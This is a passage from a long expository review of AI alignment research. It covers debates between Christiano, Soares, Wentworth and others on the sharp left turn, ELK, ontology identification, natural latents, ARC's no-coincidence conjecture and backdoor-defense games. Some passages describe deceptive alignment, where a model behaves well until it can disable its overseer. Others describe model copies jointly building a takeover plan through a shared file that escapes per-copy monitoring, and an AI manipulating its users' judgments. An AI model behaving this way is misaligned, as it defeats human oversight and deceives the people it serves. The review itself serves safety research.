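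None of these seemed fatal to him. But his answers to the last two work only if the AI is truly aligned before its abilities grow sharply, and Soares expects an AI at that stage to look aligned without being so. The objection is therefore very strong against a company like OpenMind, which has only seen good behaviour in games, but weaker against a worst-case method, which would have to work on predictors that think in many strange ways. ARC doesn't have such a method, which is a problem for Christiano.

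His main complaint was that Soares never named a computation on which the reporter would fail. He anticipated the reply that the dangerous cases are exactly the ones people can't understand, but thought theorists could study them anyway. They can take a reasoning trick that people discovered by luck and ask whether an alignment method would have worked if nobody had discovered it. Or they can suppose the AI relies on an imaginary fact that no human knows, as ARC did with a vault AI that exploited an unknown property of transistors.

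### A network with a notebook

In December 2022 Christiano discussed similar questions on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company that published the exchange. Alfour expected developers to let models work outside their own weights, for instance by taking notes on the internet. A model might then store knowledge in ways that tools for reading its weights would not detect.

Christiano asked why this would defeat the overseer. In the simplest version of his plan, one part of a network (the planner) proposes actions and another part (the overseer) judges them, and both receive the same data. If the planner proposes using a calculator, the overseer can give the proposal a low score because it looks risky. If the planner goes ahead, both receive the result. So whatever lets the planner cope with new situations should help the overseer too. He added that his own research was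 about cases where the planner has information that the overseer doesn't use in its answers.

Alfour then suggested that the AI might build a bigger system, or become part of one, and that this system would be hard to align. Christiano called this "buck-passing". If aligning the AI is hard only because it will create something else that is hard to align, somebody eventually has to say where the failure happens. He argued that people would judge the AI's plans partly by their effects on later systems, so if a later system failed, either those judgments missed something or the AI ignored them. In both cases the failure starts with the first AI. Alfour answered that consequences get harder to see as systems get more complicated. He agreed that people face the same problem when they leave more of their thinking to computers, but expected machine learning to make it extreme.

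Christiano conceded that a network with even a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the network itself. In principle, such a system could deliberately and creatively disempower everyone without anything inside the network representing this. He also broadly agreed that human feedback, adversarial training and interpretability wouldn't help with the risks Alfour was describing.

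Suppose a thousand copies of a model share a file, and each copy reads the last few lines, carries out one small step and adds the result to the file. The steps might add up to a plan for taking over, even if no copy works out what the plan is for. A reporter attached to any one copy could correctly report that the copy knew of no such plan. Developers would have to apply something like ELK to the copies and the file together, and the file isn't part of anything that gradient descent trains.

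### How likely the turn is

Soares's post also cast Rohin Shah, who had liked Christiano's methodology, as an imaginary opponent. When Shah actually replied, he took Soares to be making two claims. The first is that great ability has roughly one natural structure, so nearly any sufficiently general AI will end up with it. The second is that an AI will at some point switch from a muddle of abilities and values to this clean structure, while its alignment stays muddled.

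Shah agreed that his plans didn't deal with the sharp left turn, but said this was because he thought it was unlikely, not because he thought it would be hopeless. He also thought that if several structures are possible and the dangerous one is only the default, better oversight during training might lead to a different one. Shah was worried about AI too, but had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so confident. The researcher Richard Ngo, whom Soares had paired with Shah in the imaginary dialogue, answered that he gave Soares's view a credence of perhaps 20 percent.

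The evidence from evolution is hard to weigh because there is only one case. Soares points out that humans suddenly did far better than every other animal on measures such as flight speed, altitude and the weight they could carry. He takes this as a reason to doubt that AI abilities will always grow smoothly enough for a slightly weaker AI to keep a stronger one in check. But natural selection has no goals or foresight, so it couldn't guard against people ceasing to serve their genes, whereas developers can look for the equivalent problem in AI in advance. Soares accepts that this gives developers a better chance, though he doesn't think current proposals make good use of it.

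Some of the commenters thought he was using the wrong comparison. One gave almost no weight to how evolution shaped human values, and thought people could learn much more from how each person acquires values during life. Another said the choice matters because, if training is like evolution, each update produces a model that might think and learn for the equivalent of decades before the next update, and a sharp left turn could happen in between. If training is more like a single lifetime, the learning happens in training itself, and the AI would go through something like millions of small turns as it learned that objects persist or that it runs on a computer. Any of these could upset its alignment, but there would be no single leap after which all the old methods fail.

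### Models that reason and take notes

Models from 2025 and 2026 have some features of both pictures. Much of their improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which can produce surprising behaviour. But reinforcement learning still uses gradient descent, and a reporter could in principle learn alongside the model at every step, as Christiano proposed.

Long reasoning is closer to what Soares had in mind. A model may write thousands of words before it answers and, without any change to its weights, solve a problem that it couldn't have solved in one pass. Memory goes further, because a model that saves notes can use today's discoveries next week, much as people use what earlier generations wrote down. Alfour was right to expect this. But many of the notes are in ordinary language, which people can read as long as the words mean what they seem to mean.

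So some abilities come from outside gradient descent, and a method that tracks only changes in the weights would miss them. This doesn't show that an AI will, by itself, become far more capable than its training made it. Training taught these models to reason at length and to use their notes, and developers still train new models when they want much better ones. The faults described earlier, such as overselling work, appeared during this ordinary progress, without a sudden break between an aligned stage and a misaligned one.

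Soares wouldn't take much comfort from that. In June 2022 he said in advance that he wouldn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy, because he expected models to improve on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. He thought people already had most of the evidence they would get, so sceptics would stay unconvinced until it was too late, and he called this an inconvenient property of his view. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could only hope to recognize those levels when he saw them. This makes it very hard to say whether the models of 2026 are evidence against his view.

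Christiano expected more warning. In the Conjecture discussion, he said that if deceptive alignment turns out to be a real problem, the chance that researchers could study it in the laboratory is over 50 percent. He thought AI companies would be persuaded by seeing a model behave well as long as an overseer can correct it, then disable the overseer once it is clever enough, without any failed attempts along the way. This would be a small-scale version of a sharp left turn. But he also thought that deceptive alignment might arrive without such a warning, or that people might see the danger and be unable to fix it.

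MIRI's later statements rely less on a particular kind of leap in abilities. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, repeats the comparison with evolution for general readers. It argues that developers can only practise on AIs too weak to take over, and that their methods then have to work the first time on one strong enough to do so. This could be true even if abilities grew gradually. The argument is also close to Christiano's reason for wanting methods that don't depend on luck, although Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should stop building such systems.

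In the 2022 post, Soares credited a few MIRI-supported researchers, including Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, with trying to solve the hard problem, and said the same of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. But he expected research like MIRI's, at the pace of the previous ten years, to take a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind. He thought the problem was about as hard as other scientific problems that people had solved, and that almost nobody was working on it.

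### Whether a problem needs an example

Facts about AI progress won't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Wentworth. Wentworth thought Christiano was assuming that it is easy to turn a vague problem into a concrete one. If making the problem concrete is the hard part of alignment, people who work only on problems they can already state clearly may never reach it.

Wentworth would look at many plans that seem to fail in similar ways, trust the feeling that they have something in common, and try to define it. Meanwhile he would ignore most plans that don't address it. He said that refusing to use evidence nobody can formalize yet is like claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is over. He also worried that Christiano's approach would overlook dangers nobody had thought of.

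Christiano replied that a problem could be "concrete" without being formal. He wanted people to give examples of plans that the problem would ruin, say where in each plan it would appear, and change their minds if it didn't appear there. ARC could do this for deceptive alignment, for ontology mismatches, and for the problem that debate fails if people are too easy to manipulate.

He would have accepted Wentworth's procedure if people had looked at many otherwise promising plans and seen them all fail because of a sharp left turn. But existing plans fail for simpler reasons first, so nobody had seen this pattern. He didn't object to a vague sense that there is a deeper problem. He thought a real pattern should show up in some case, and that the best way to study it was to find the simplest such case, as physicists do with a phenomenon that confuses them. He compared this to cryptographers'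 work on known attacks. Wentworth called it a good reply and wrote that he basically accepted it.

Elsewhere in the comments, Wentworth still maintained that Christiano was throwing away useful evidence. Another commenter objected that a researcher could spend forever trying to define a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth answered that such a researcher would probably find no pattern to begin with, or would notice the mistake while trying to define it.

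Christiano's standard seems reasonable, since it requires far less than a definition or a proof. He asked only that dangers without an example not decide which research to abandon. Treating all such dangers as unreal would be too strict. Alfour soon came close to meeting the standard with his example of a network that has a notebook. People can describe and build such a system, and Christiano agreed that its most dangerous thinking might not be visible inside the network. ELK could still be useful, because the same network may also know many things that people need it to report. But the example gives ARC's breaker a definite case to use, which the sharp left turn by itself did not.

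## Can the programme do without a theory of goals?

If ELK worked, people could find out whether any given plan would leave the diamond in its vault. They would still need a way to turn honest answers into a goal for an AI, including in situations much harder to judge than a burglary. Ontology identification began as a version of this problem in agent foundations, ten years before the ELK report. Researchers in that field wanted to know how an AI could keep its goal when its picture of the world changed. ARC took on part of the problem and postponed the rest.

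### A goal that outlasts its theory

As far as Christiano and colleagues know, Peter de Blanc was the first to write about the problem, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagined an AI that understands classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its theory, the temperature depends on how atoms move. The AI then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined. Its new model of the world is better but might not include atoms at all, and the AI can no longer tell how well it is achieving its goal.

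Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what the AI senses, since its sensors stay the same when its theory changes. AIXI, the ideal agent that Demski and Garrabrant criticized, maximizes a reward signal, for example. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because people care about the world rather than the signal, and the AI might manipulate the signal.

He tried to translate the goal instead. Let U₀(t) be the value the AI gave to state t in its old model, and let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to t. The new value of s is then

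U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

De Blanc looked for the translation φ that came closest to making the two models interchangeable. The AI should be able to translate its situation into the old model, use that model to predict what an action would do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives. The same should work in the other direction.

He tested this on an AI that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation that de Blanc's program found in ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. So the AI still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

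De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. Christiano and colleagues also found a counterexample to it. When a thief feeds the vault's camera a perfect false picture, everything people can observe continues as if the diamond were safe. The state in the human model that best reproduces this is "the diamond is safe", so de Blanc's method matches the theft with that state, which is the same mistake the human simulator makes.

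### The diamond maximizer

In Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) turned the problem into a challenge by asking for a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, and it counts as diamond while bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If nobody can specify even this program, the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

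A companion article, *Ontology identification*, works through the obvious attempts. One is to give AIXI the goal of making diamonds, but nobody has a rule for finding diamonds inside the arbitrary programs it treats as possible worlds. Asking AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, since it could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

The next attempt is to let the AI consider only universes made of classical atoms, so that "carbon atom" always means something. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the AI then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but this one can't, because its theories allow nothing smaller than an atom. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics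 and sending the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and would take no interest in any diamonds we could make.

An AI might have this problem long before it discovered any new physics, because it could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its calculations. It could ask the programmers what they meant, but it would also have to find the programmers in its new model. If it had learned that programmers were made of carbon atoms, it might no longer be able to identify any.

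A new theory also raises questions that the old goal didn't cover. Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. It does under Yudkowsky's definition, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have settled the matter in advance. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and chimpanzees have only some of the parts of one, so redefining "person" in terms of those parts means deciding a moral question.

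*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle. If a method could learn to translate all our concepts from a limited set of answers to objective questions, and translating them correctly requires understanding our values, where did the information about our values come from? One reader's first reaction was that it came from assuming that every question, even a borderline one, has a true answer.

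### What ELK keeps and what it drops

ARC largely avoids this puzzle by leaving borderline questions unanswered. Christiano and colleagues considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", and they give significant credit to researchers at MIRI, who worked on the problem long before them. The central difficulty is still matching an AI's model of the world with a human one. But ARC asks only for answers that are clear to anyone who understands what happened, whereas the goal of the older work was a translation good enough to judge unfamiliar futures.

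ARC also changed the setting. De Blanc and Yudkowsky wrote about an agent that has to carry its own goal over into a new theory. They could suppose that its designers chose how it represents the world. *Ontology identification* suggests, for instance, that designers might restrict an AI to causal models so that they could look for "the cause of a picture of a diamond". ARC has to work with whatever gradient descent produces, and the resulting predictor need not have a goal or anything much like a model of the world.

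To see what "narrow" means, suppose an AI puts a strawberry on a plate. If it assembled the strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry, and ELK doesn't have to settle this. But they can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history. The AI may be unable to explain in human terms how it made the strawberry, but it could reply that something happened which people wouldn't understand, and that answer is enough for anyone who wanted an ordinary strawberry to reject this one.

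This can work even when the human theory is wrong. Suppose people think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say there was miasma, because something real lies behind the pattern people use the word for. If a murderer poisoned all ten, it should say there wasn't. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzier here, and they wouldn't reject a training method over a question about miasma.

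### From simple answers to a utility function

Nobody can ask a narrow reporter which future is best. Christiano and colleagues nonetheless think that narrow answers may be enough to direct a very powerful AI. Their proposal is a form of indirect normativity, which means defining an AI's goal by a process for working out what is good instead of by a description of it. An appendix to the ELK report sketches the process for an AI that belongs to one person:

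1. The AI predicts many possible futures. Its owner uses ELK to compare what happens to them over the next 24 hours in each. If they miss a meal in one future and eat in another, they will probably prefer the second.
2. From all the people in these futures, the owner picks the one they would most trust with further decisions. This will usually be the owner a day later, though it could be somebody else, for example if the owner is about to die.
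3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick, then whom the next one would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The owner only has to recognize a good day and a trustworthy successor, not evaluate the distant future. Later people in the chain may be wise enough to answer questions that the owner can't understand, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. The AI doesn't need to know their answers in advance, because it can keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and let them use that influence once they have worked out what they want.

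The sketch depends on four assumptions:

- An AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it carries out complicated plans to gain influence.
- People are willing to let AI mostly wait for future humans to decide what is good, and meanwhile do only the basics by today's moral standards.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

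The last assumption has to hold at every step. If each choice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently ruining the process, a chain of 1,000 daily choices would survive with a probability of

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because what someone does today affects who they will be tomorrow, and nobody has any other way of becoming wiser. The reply is fair as long as the AI doesn't make the errors more likely, but an AI that stands to gain from people's conclusions could do that.

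### A good world or a persuaded user

Suppose you watch a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has designed to make people value paperclips. Five years later, after what feels like careful thought, you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. Nothing in between looked wrong, so a narrow reporter has no problem to report. It can report that you are alive and that nobody has replaced you with an actor, but it can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand from ordinary chance.

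Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with this manipulation without detecting it. Before you saw the advertisement, you had no strong preference about which of a thousand advertisements you would see. If 999 of the resulting versions of you think a world full of paperclips would be bad, and one thinks it would be wonderful, the AI can go by the majority.

But an unusual outcome can also be the healthy one. Suppose most mixtures of gases would drive people mad too gradually for them to notice, and ordinary air is one of the few that wouldn't. A majority vote over possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions people reach when mad. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI overrule the majority if it has a good argument, for example, that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. The AI therefore needs some understanding of what makes human judgment reliable.

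The AI also has to work out what you would have thought if things had gone differently. This is hardest when other agents are making choices, because the AI has to consider what else they might have done. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem showed how badly an obvious account of "what would happen if" can fail. The ELK report says it is fairly plausible that counterfactuals will remain an open problem for this scheme even if somebody solves narrow ELK. The report doesn't settle whether they will raise the same philosophical questions as other research on counterfactuals.

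An AI might also manipulate its own users, since it could be easier to make them happy with the result than to achieve anything. The proposed remedy is to have people in one possible future judge a different one. Here is an invented example with scores out of 10:

| What the AI does | Score from the people in that future | Score from the people in the other future |
|---|---|---|
| Earns money for its owner | 7 | 9 |
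| Persuades its owner to be happy with nothing | 10 | 1 |

If people judge their own future, persuasion wins. If they judge the other future, earning money wins, because an owner who is happy with nothing would also be happy with money. But if the AI persuades its owner that money is evil, that owner might give the future with money a 0, and persuasion would win again by 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge serious complications, especially that judges may not want the same things as the people whose future they are judging, but they think the basic idea can probably work.

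### The most neglected part of the agenda

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made little further progress on these questions by 2026. Mike Winer, writing for ARC, calls the question of what to align a model to "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda". ARC's plan for a trained model requires a mathematical function that scores how good the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, are. The function can be far too slow to use in practice, but someone has to define it.

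Winer describes two approaches and thinks the best current plans combine them. An AI could defer to what its user will actually decide later, which he calls corrigibility, or to its own guess about what an idealized version of the user would decide, which is indirect normativity. With corrigibility, users can correct an AI that misunderstands them, but the AI may influence what they decide. Indirect normativity avoids that problem because the AI can't influence an idealized user, but the outcome then depends on how someone defines "idealized" and how well the AI guesses.

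Winer finds a modest version most plausible, in which the AI helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions until the user is ready to answer them. He insists that distinguishing a good world from one the user merely thinks is good is a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle. Mechanistic anomaly detection, if it worked, might expose hacked cameras. But in the advertisement case nobody has touched a camera, so a detector would have to recognize an abnormal cause of the user's opinions.

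He suspects ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model to do either. But ARC hasn't worked out how, and he doesn't expect to be able to test any method for years. He adds that few people understand both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment well enough to work on the question.

Christiano seems less troubled by the gap. His list of ARC's most ambitious goals in *Returning to ARC* includes nothing about choosing what to align a model to. Leaving that choice for later makes sense if finding explanations is the main obstacle, as he expects, because even a perfect definition of a good outcome would be of little use without a way to train for it. But ARC could then achieve everything on the list and still have to make the choice.

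### Concepts before agents

Wentworth's research offers a middle course by looking for a theory of concepts before a theory of agents. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of two possible worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person would much prefer the other world but ranks the two about equally, because the pictures don't show the genocide. People care about things they believe exist but don't observe directly. Statisticians call such unobserved quantities latent variables, and an AI with a better model of the world may have no variables that correspond to ours.

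Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same problem as ontology identification. But they look for a training method that copes with any mismatch, whereas Wentworth asks which concepts should have a counterpart in any good model. In *Natural Latents* (2025), he and David Lorell give conditions under which a translation must exist. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

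- Mediation: once you know Λ, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

De Blanc's temperature is a good example. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of a sealed box of gas that has had time to settle. Each half contains enough molecules for you to work out the temperature from it alone. Once you know the temperature, the exact movements in one half give you almost no information about those in the other. So both conditions hold approximately.

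Now suppose someone replaces the old theory with a new one that makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but explains the connection between them with a different variable M. If Λ is a natural latent, it must be possible to calculate Λ from M:

1. By redundancy, Λ = f(X₁) and also Λ = g(X₂), for some functions f and g.
2. M explains the whole connection between the two parts, so for any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Then f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too.
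3. But both are equal to Λ. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so each value of M allows just one value of Λ.

A quantum theory of the gas must therefore contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if atoms do not appear in it. The guarantee also requires redundancy. A new theory could use either X₁ or X₂ as its M, so a variable that can always be translated must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

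This result is about when a goal can survive a change of theory, and it doesn't mention agents' goals. But it doesn't apply directly to the vault, because the predictor knows about tricks that people have never thought of and so makes different predictions from theirs. Redundancy also fails if someone can feed the camera a perfect false picture, since the camera's output no longer reveals whether the diamond is there. There may be natural latents over other parts of the vault, but somebody has to work out which parts, and which words refer to them. *Natural Latents* leaves that work to the people or machines trying to communicate, and calls its conditions a first step.

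Wentworth and Lorell also expect many systems to represent natural latents without being designed to, because such variables are a compact way to predict one part of the world from another. If they are right, translating a trained network's concepts could be much easier than ARC's worst case suggests. Somebody would still have to choose which concepts the AI's goals should refer to, because being a natural latent, as temperature is, doesn't make something valuable.

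### Which notions come back

ARC can avoid defining "agent", "goal" and "deception" for the system it inspects, as long as the questions concern things like diamonds and people's physical safety. It can also do without exact definitions of "diamond" and "person", because it rejects a plan as soon as the answer becomes doubtful. The diamond maximizer needed an exact definition of "diamond", since it had to evaluate every possible arrangement of matter.

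The programme leaves questions about what is ultimately good, including how much chimpanzees matter, to future people. Postponing these questions does not answer them, but it is reasonable because nobody can answer them today. The choice between an actual and an idealized judge is harder to postpone, because an AI that acts on people's behalf has to defer to somebody from the start.

The programme can't postpone explaining how people form judgments and how others can corrupt those judgments. Its AI has to tell persuasion from learning, and may have to work out what someone would have concluded under different influences. These questions are close to what Demski and Garrabrant called robust delegation, in which a weaker agent has to trust a stronger one to pursue goals that the weaker agent can't fully state. ARC has shifted much of the problem from understanding the machine to understanding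 its users. This may help, because researchers can study people, and people already know a good deal about lies and propaganda. But the ELK report only sketches the account of human judgment that the programme needs.

How soon ARC needs a theory of goals depends on what the AI is for. A developer who only wants to prevent obvious disasters, such as a coup or the sabotage of a newer model's training, could do a great deal with a rough test for them. The ELK report says that an AI has to plan for the far future only if it is competing with an unaligned AI that seeks power for itself. People would then be relying on their own AI to gain influence on their behalf, and they would need to know that it hadn't gained influence over them.

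## Do usable explanations of trained networks exist?

Mechanistic anomaly detection and the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimates of rare disasters both need an explanation of what a trained model does. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining "explanation", finding explanations of important behaviour, and checking whether the usual explanation applies to a new case. ARC thought it was most likely to fail at finding explanations, because it had no simple account of why this should be possible.

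A trained network's behavior might have no short explanation, or it might have one that nobody could find with reasonable effort. ARC has a conjecture about whether such explanations exist and a plan for finding them while the network trains.

### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers argued that his colleagues believe so many statements they can't prove because of the no-coincidence principle, the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why.

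The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven.

A trained network is also an outrageous coincidence, since it predicts text far better than a network with random weights. If Gowers is right, something about the structure of the weights explains this. But his principle is informal and therefore hard to argue about, so ARC's researchers looked for a precise version.

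*A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman published with the Alignment Research Center in 2025, is about reversible circuits. These turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A string is "marked" here if its last n bits are all zeros. The coincidence in question is a circuit that never turns a marked input into a marked output.

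Suppose n is 10. There are 2²⁰ marked inputs, or about a million. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving a marked output, so we should expect about 1,024 marked outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

which for n = 10 is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and anybody who looks at its gates can see why it never gives a marked output for a marked input.

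Neyman's conjecture is that there is always a reason like this, and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is a program V, the verifier, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and either accepts or rejects them. It runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It also meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
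- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

V certifies only that a circuit has some structure that makes the property plausible, not that the property holds. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The scrambled part has only 2ⁿ marked inputs, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of a marked output, so about 37 percent of such circuits have the property by chance. V must accept all of these, but it probably can't distinguish them from the circuits without the property, so it may have to accept those too.

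If the 99 percent were raised to 100, so that V never wrongly accepted a random circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this equality means that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof of that fact that a computer can check quickly. Most experts, and ARC, think the equality is false. The 99 percent version is much weaker because nearly all random objects look random. For example, V could accept any circuit with unusual proportions of gate types and still accept very few random ones.

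ARC also chose a property that V couldn't check just by testing inputs. In an earlier version, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, so a verifier could have tried a few inputs and ignored the advice. With marked strings, a typical circuit gives a marked output only about once in 2ⁿ tries, so for large n a verifier would almost never see one.

### Evidence and amendments

In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers described a simpler case that they had been able to prove. Take three groups of n points, and link each pair of points from different groups with a probability of about 1/√n. There are n³ possible triangles, and each needs three links, so the average number of triangles is about

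n³ × (1/√n)³ = n^1.5

A network with far more triangles than this, say n^1.8, would be an outrageous coincidence. The researchers found that short advice can always show a verifier some structure behind it, but they thought triangles were too simple for the result to mean much.

They also experimented with small reversible circuits. When they picked one at random from those with the property, the reason it had the property was obvious on inspection. Nobody knows whether this holds for large circuits. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

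One commenter thought that most true statements in mathematics have no explanation shorter than "we checked it", a view associated with the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Hilton replied that ARC doesn't expect a reason for every surprising fact. For example, if each of the 1,024 statements that take ten bits to specify had a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten would be true by chance, and there would be no reason to look for explanations. ARC's claim is about coincidences so unlikely that not even one would be expected by chance among all the statements of that length.

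Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, thought he had found a case against the general principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of 4, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for this. To keep the principle, they have to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it. Matolcsi called this an awkward belief to base an alignment programme on.

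The choice of 99 percent was somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weaker version, together with one more plausible assumption, implies arbitrarily strong versions. There is a limit to how fast V can be in the stronger versions, though. If V's running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the share of random circuits V may accept, V could run in polynomial time even with ε smaller than 1 divided by the number of circuits. V would then never be wrong, and NP would equal coNP.

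Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation by October 2026.

### From circuits to networks

ARC cares about neural networks, and John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have tried to state the conjecture for them. They first needed networks that behave like random functions, so that a coincidence would be surprising. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) identifies which wide networks with random weights behave this way.

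The answer depends on the activation function σ, the fixed function that the network applies to each number between layers. Let k be the correlation between a neuron's values on two different inputs. With suitably scaled weights, the correlation one layer later is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where z₁ and z₂ follow standard bell curves and have correlation k. If k is 0, this becomes E[σ(z)]²/E[σ(z)²], which is zero only if σ has an average of zero.

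ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π), and its square has an average of 1/2, so two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one such layer. The correlation rises to 0.49 after the second layer and 0.60 after the third, and it keeps approaching 1, so a deep random ReLU network produces nearly the same output for almost all inputs. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve, has an average of zero, so the correlations shrink towards zero instead. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU has the same effect.

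Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a conjecture about tanh networks of width n, though they are agnostic about whether it is true. The inputs are all lists of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the coincidence is that no input gives an output whose numbers are all negative.

As stated, though, the coincidence doesn't seem to be rare enough. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output. If the outputs behave independently, a random network has no such output about 37 percent of the time. A verifier that accepted all of those networks couldn't also reject 99 percent of random ones. This looks easy to repair. For example, asking about only half of the output numbers would make the coincidence extremely rare.

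A more serious gap between these networks and Neyman's circuits is in how weakly their outputs are known to depend on each other. Researchers have proved that this dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits, but Dunbar and Aaronson could show only that it is polynomially small for the networks, except perhaps for exponentially wide ones. Random networks are also only a baseline, because the conjecture that ARC needs is about trained networks.

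### Hiding a program's structure

Even if every surprising circuit has a short explanation, someone might be able to hide that explanation. In cryptography, an indistinguishability obfuscator is a procedure that scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell from a scrambled version which one it came from. Most cryptographers believe such procedures exist. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues have proposed building one from reversible circuits by making many small random changes that preserve the circuit's behaviour.

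Suppose somebody scrambles the circuit that flips every bit. The scrambled circuit still never turns a marked input into a marked output, but the reason might no longer be apparent from its gates. This doesn't refute Neyman's conjecture, because the advice could consist of the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. A verifier could repeat the scrambling and check that this produces the same circuit. But an analyst who has only the scrambled circuit may have no feasible way to find that advice.

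ARC studied this danger through backdoors. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender. It uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
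4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against any attacker. The defender can examine the function in full, but only has to judge one input at a time. The game is set up this way because cryptographers had already shown how to plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect by examining a model without a particular input to check.

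The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose F contains only functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose the function that outputs 1 on it, then replace that function with one that outputs 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would see a random function from F and a random input, and could only guess.

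With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and it measures how many examples one needs to learn a function from F. Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

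where Θ means "up to a constant factor". So the defender wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d.

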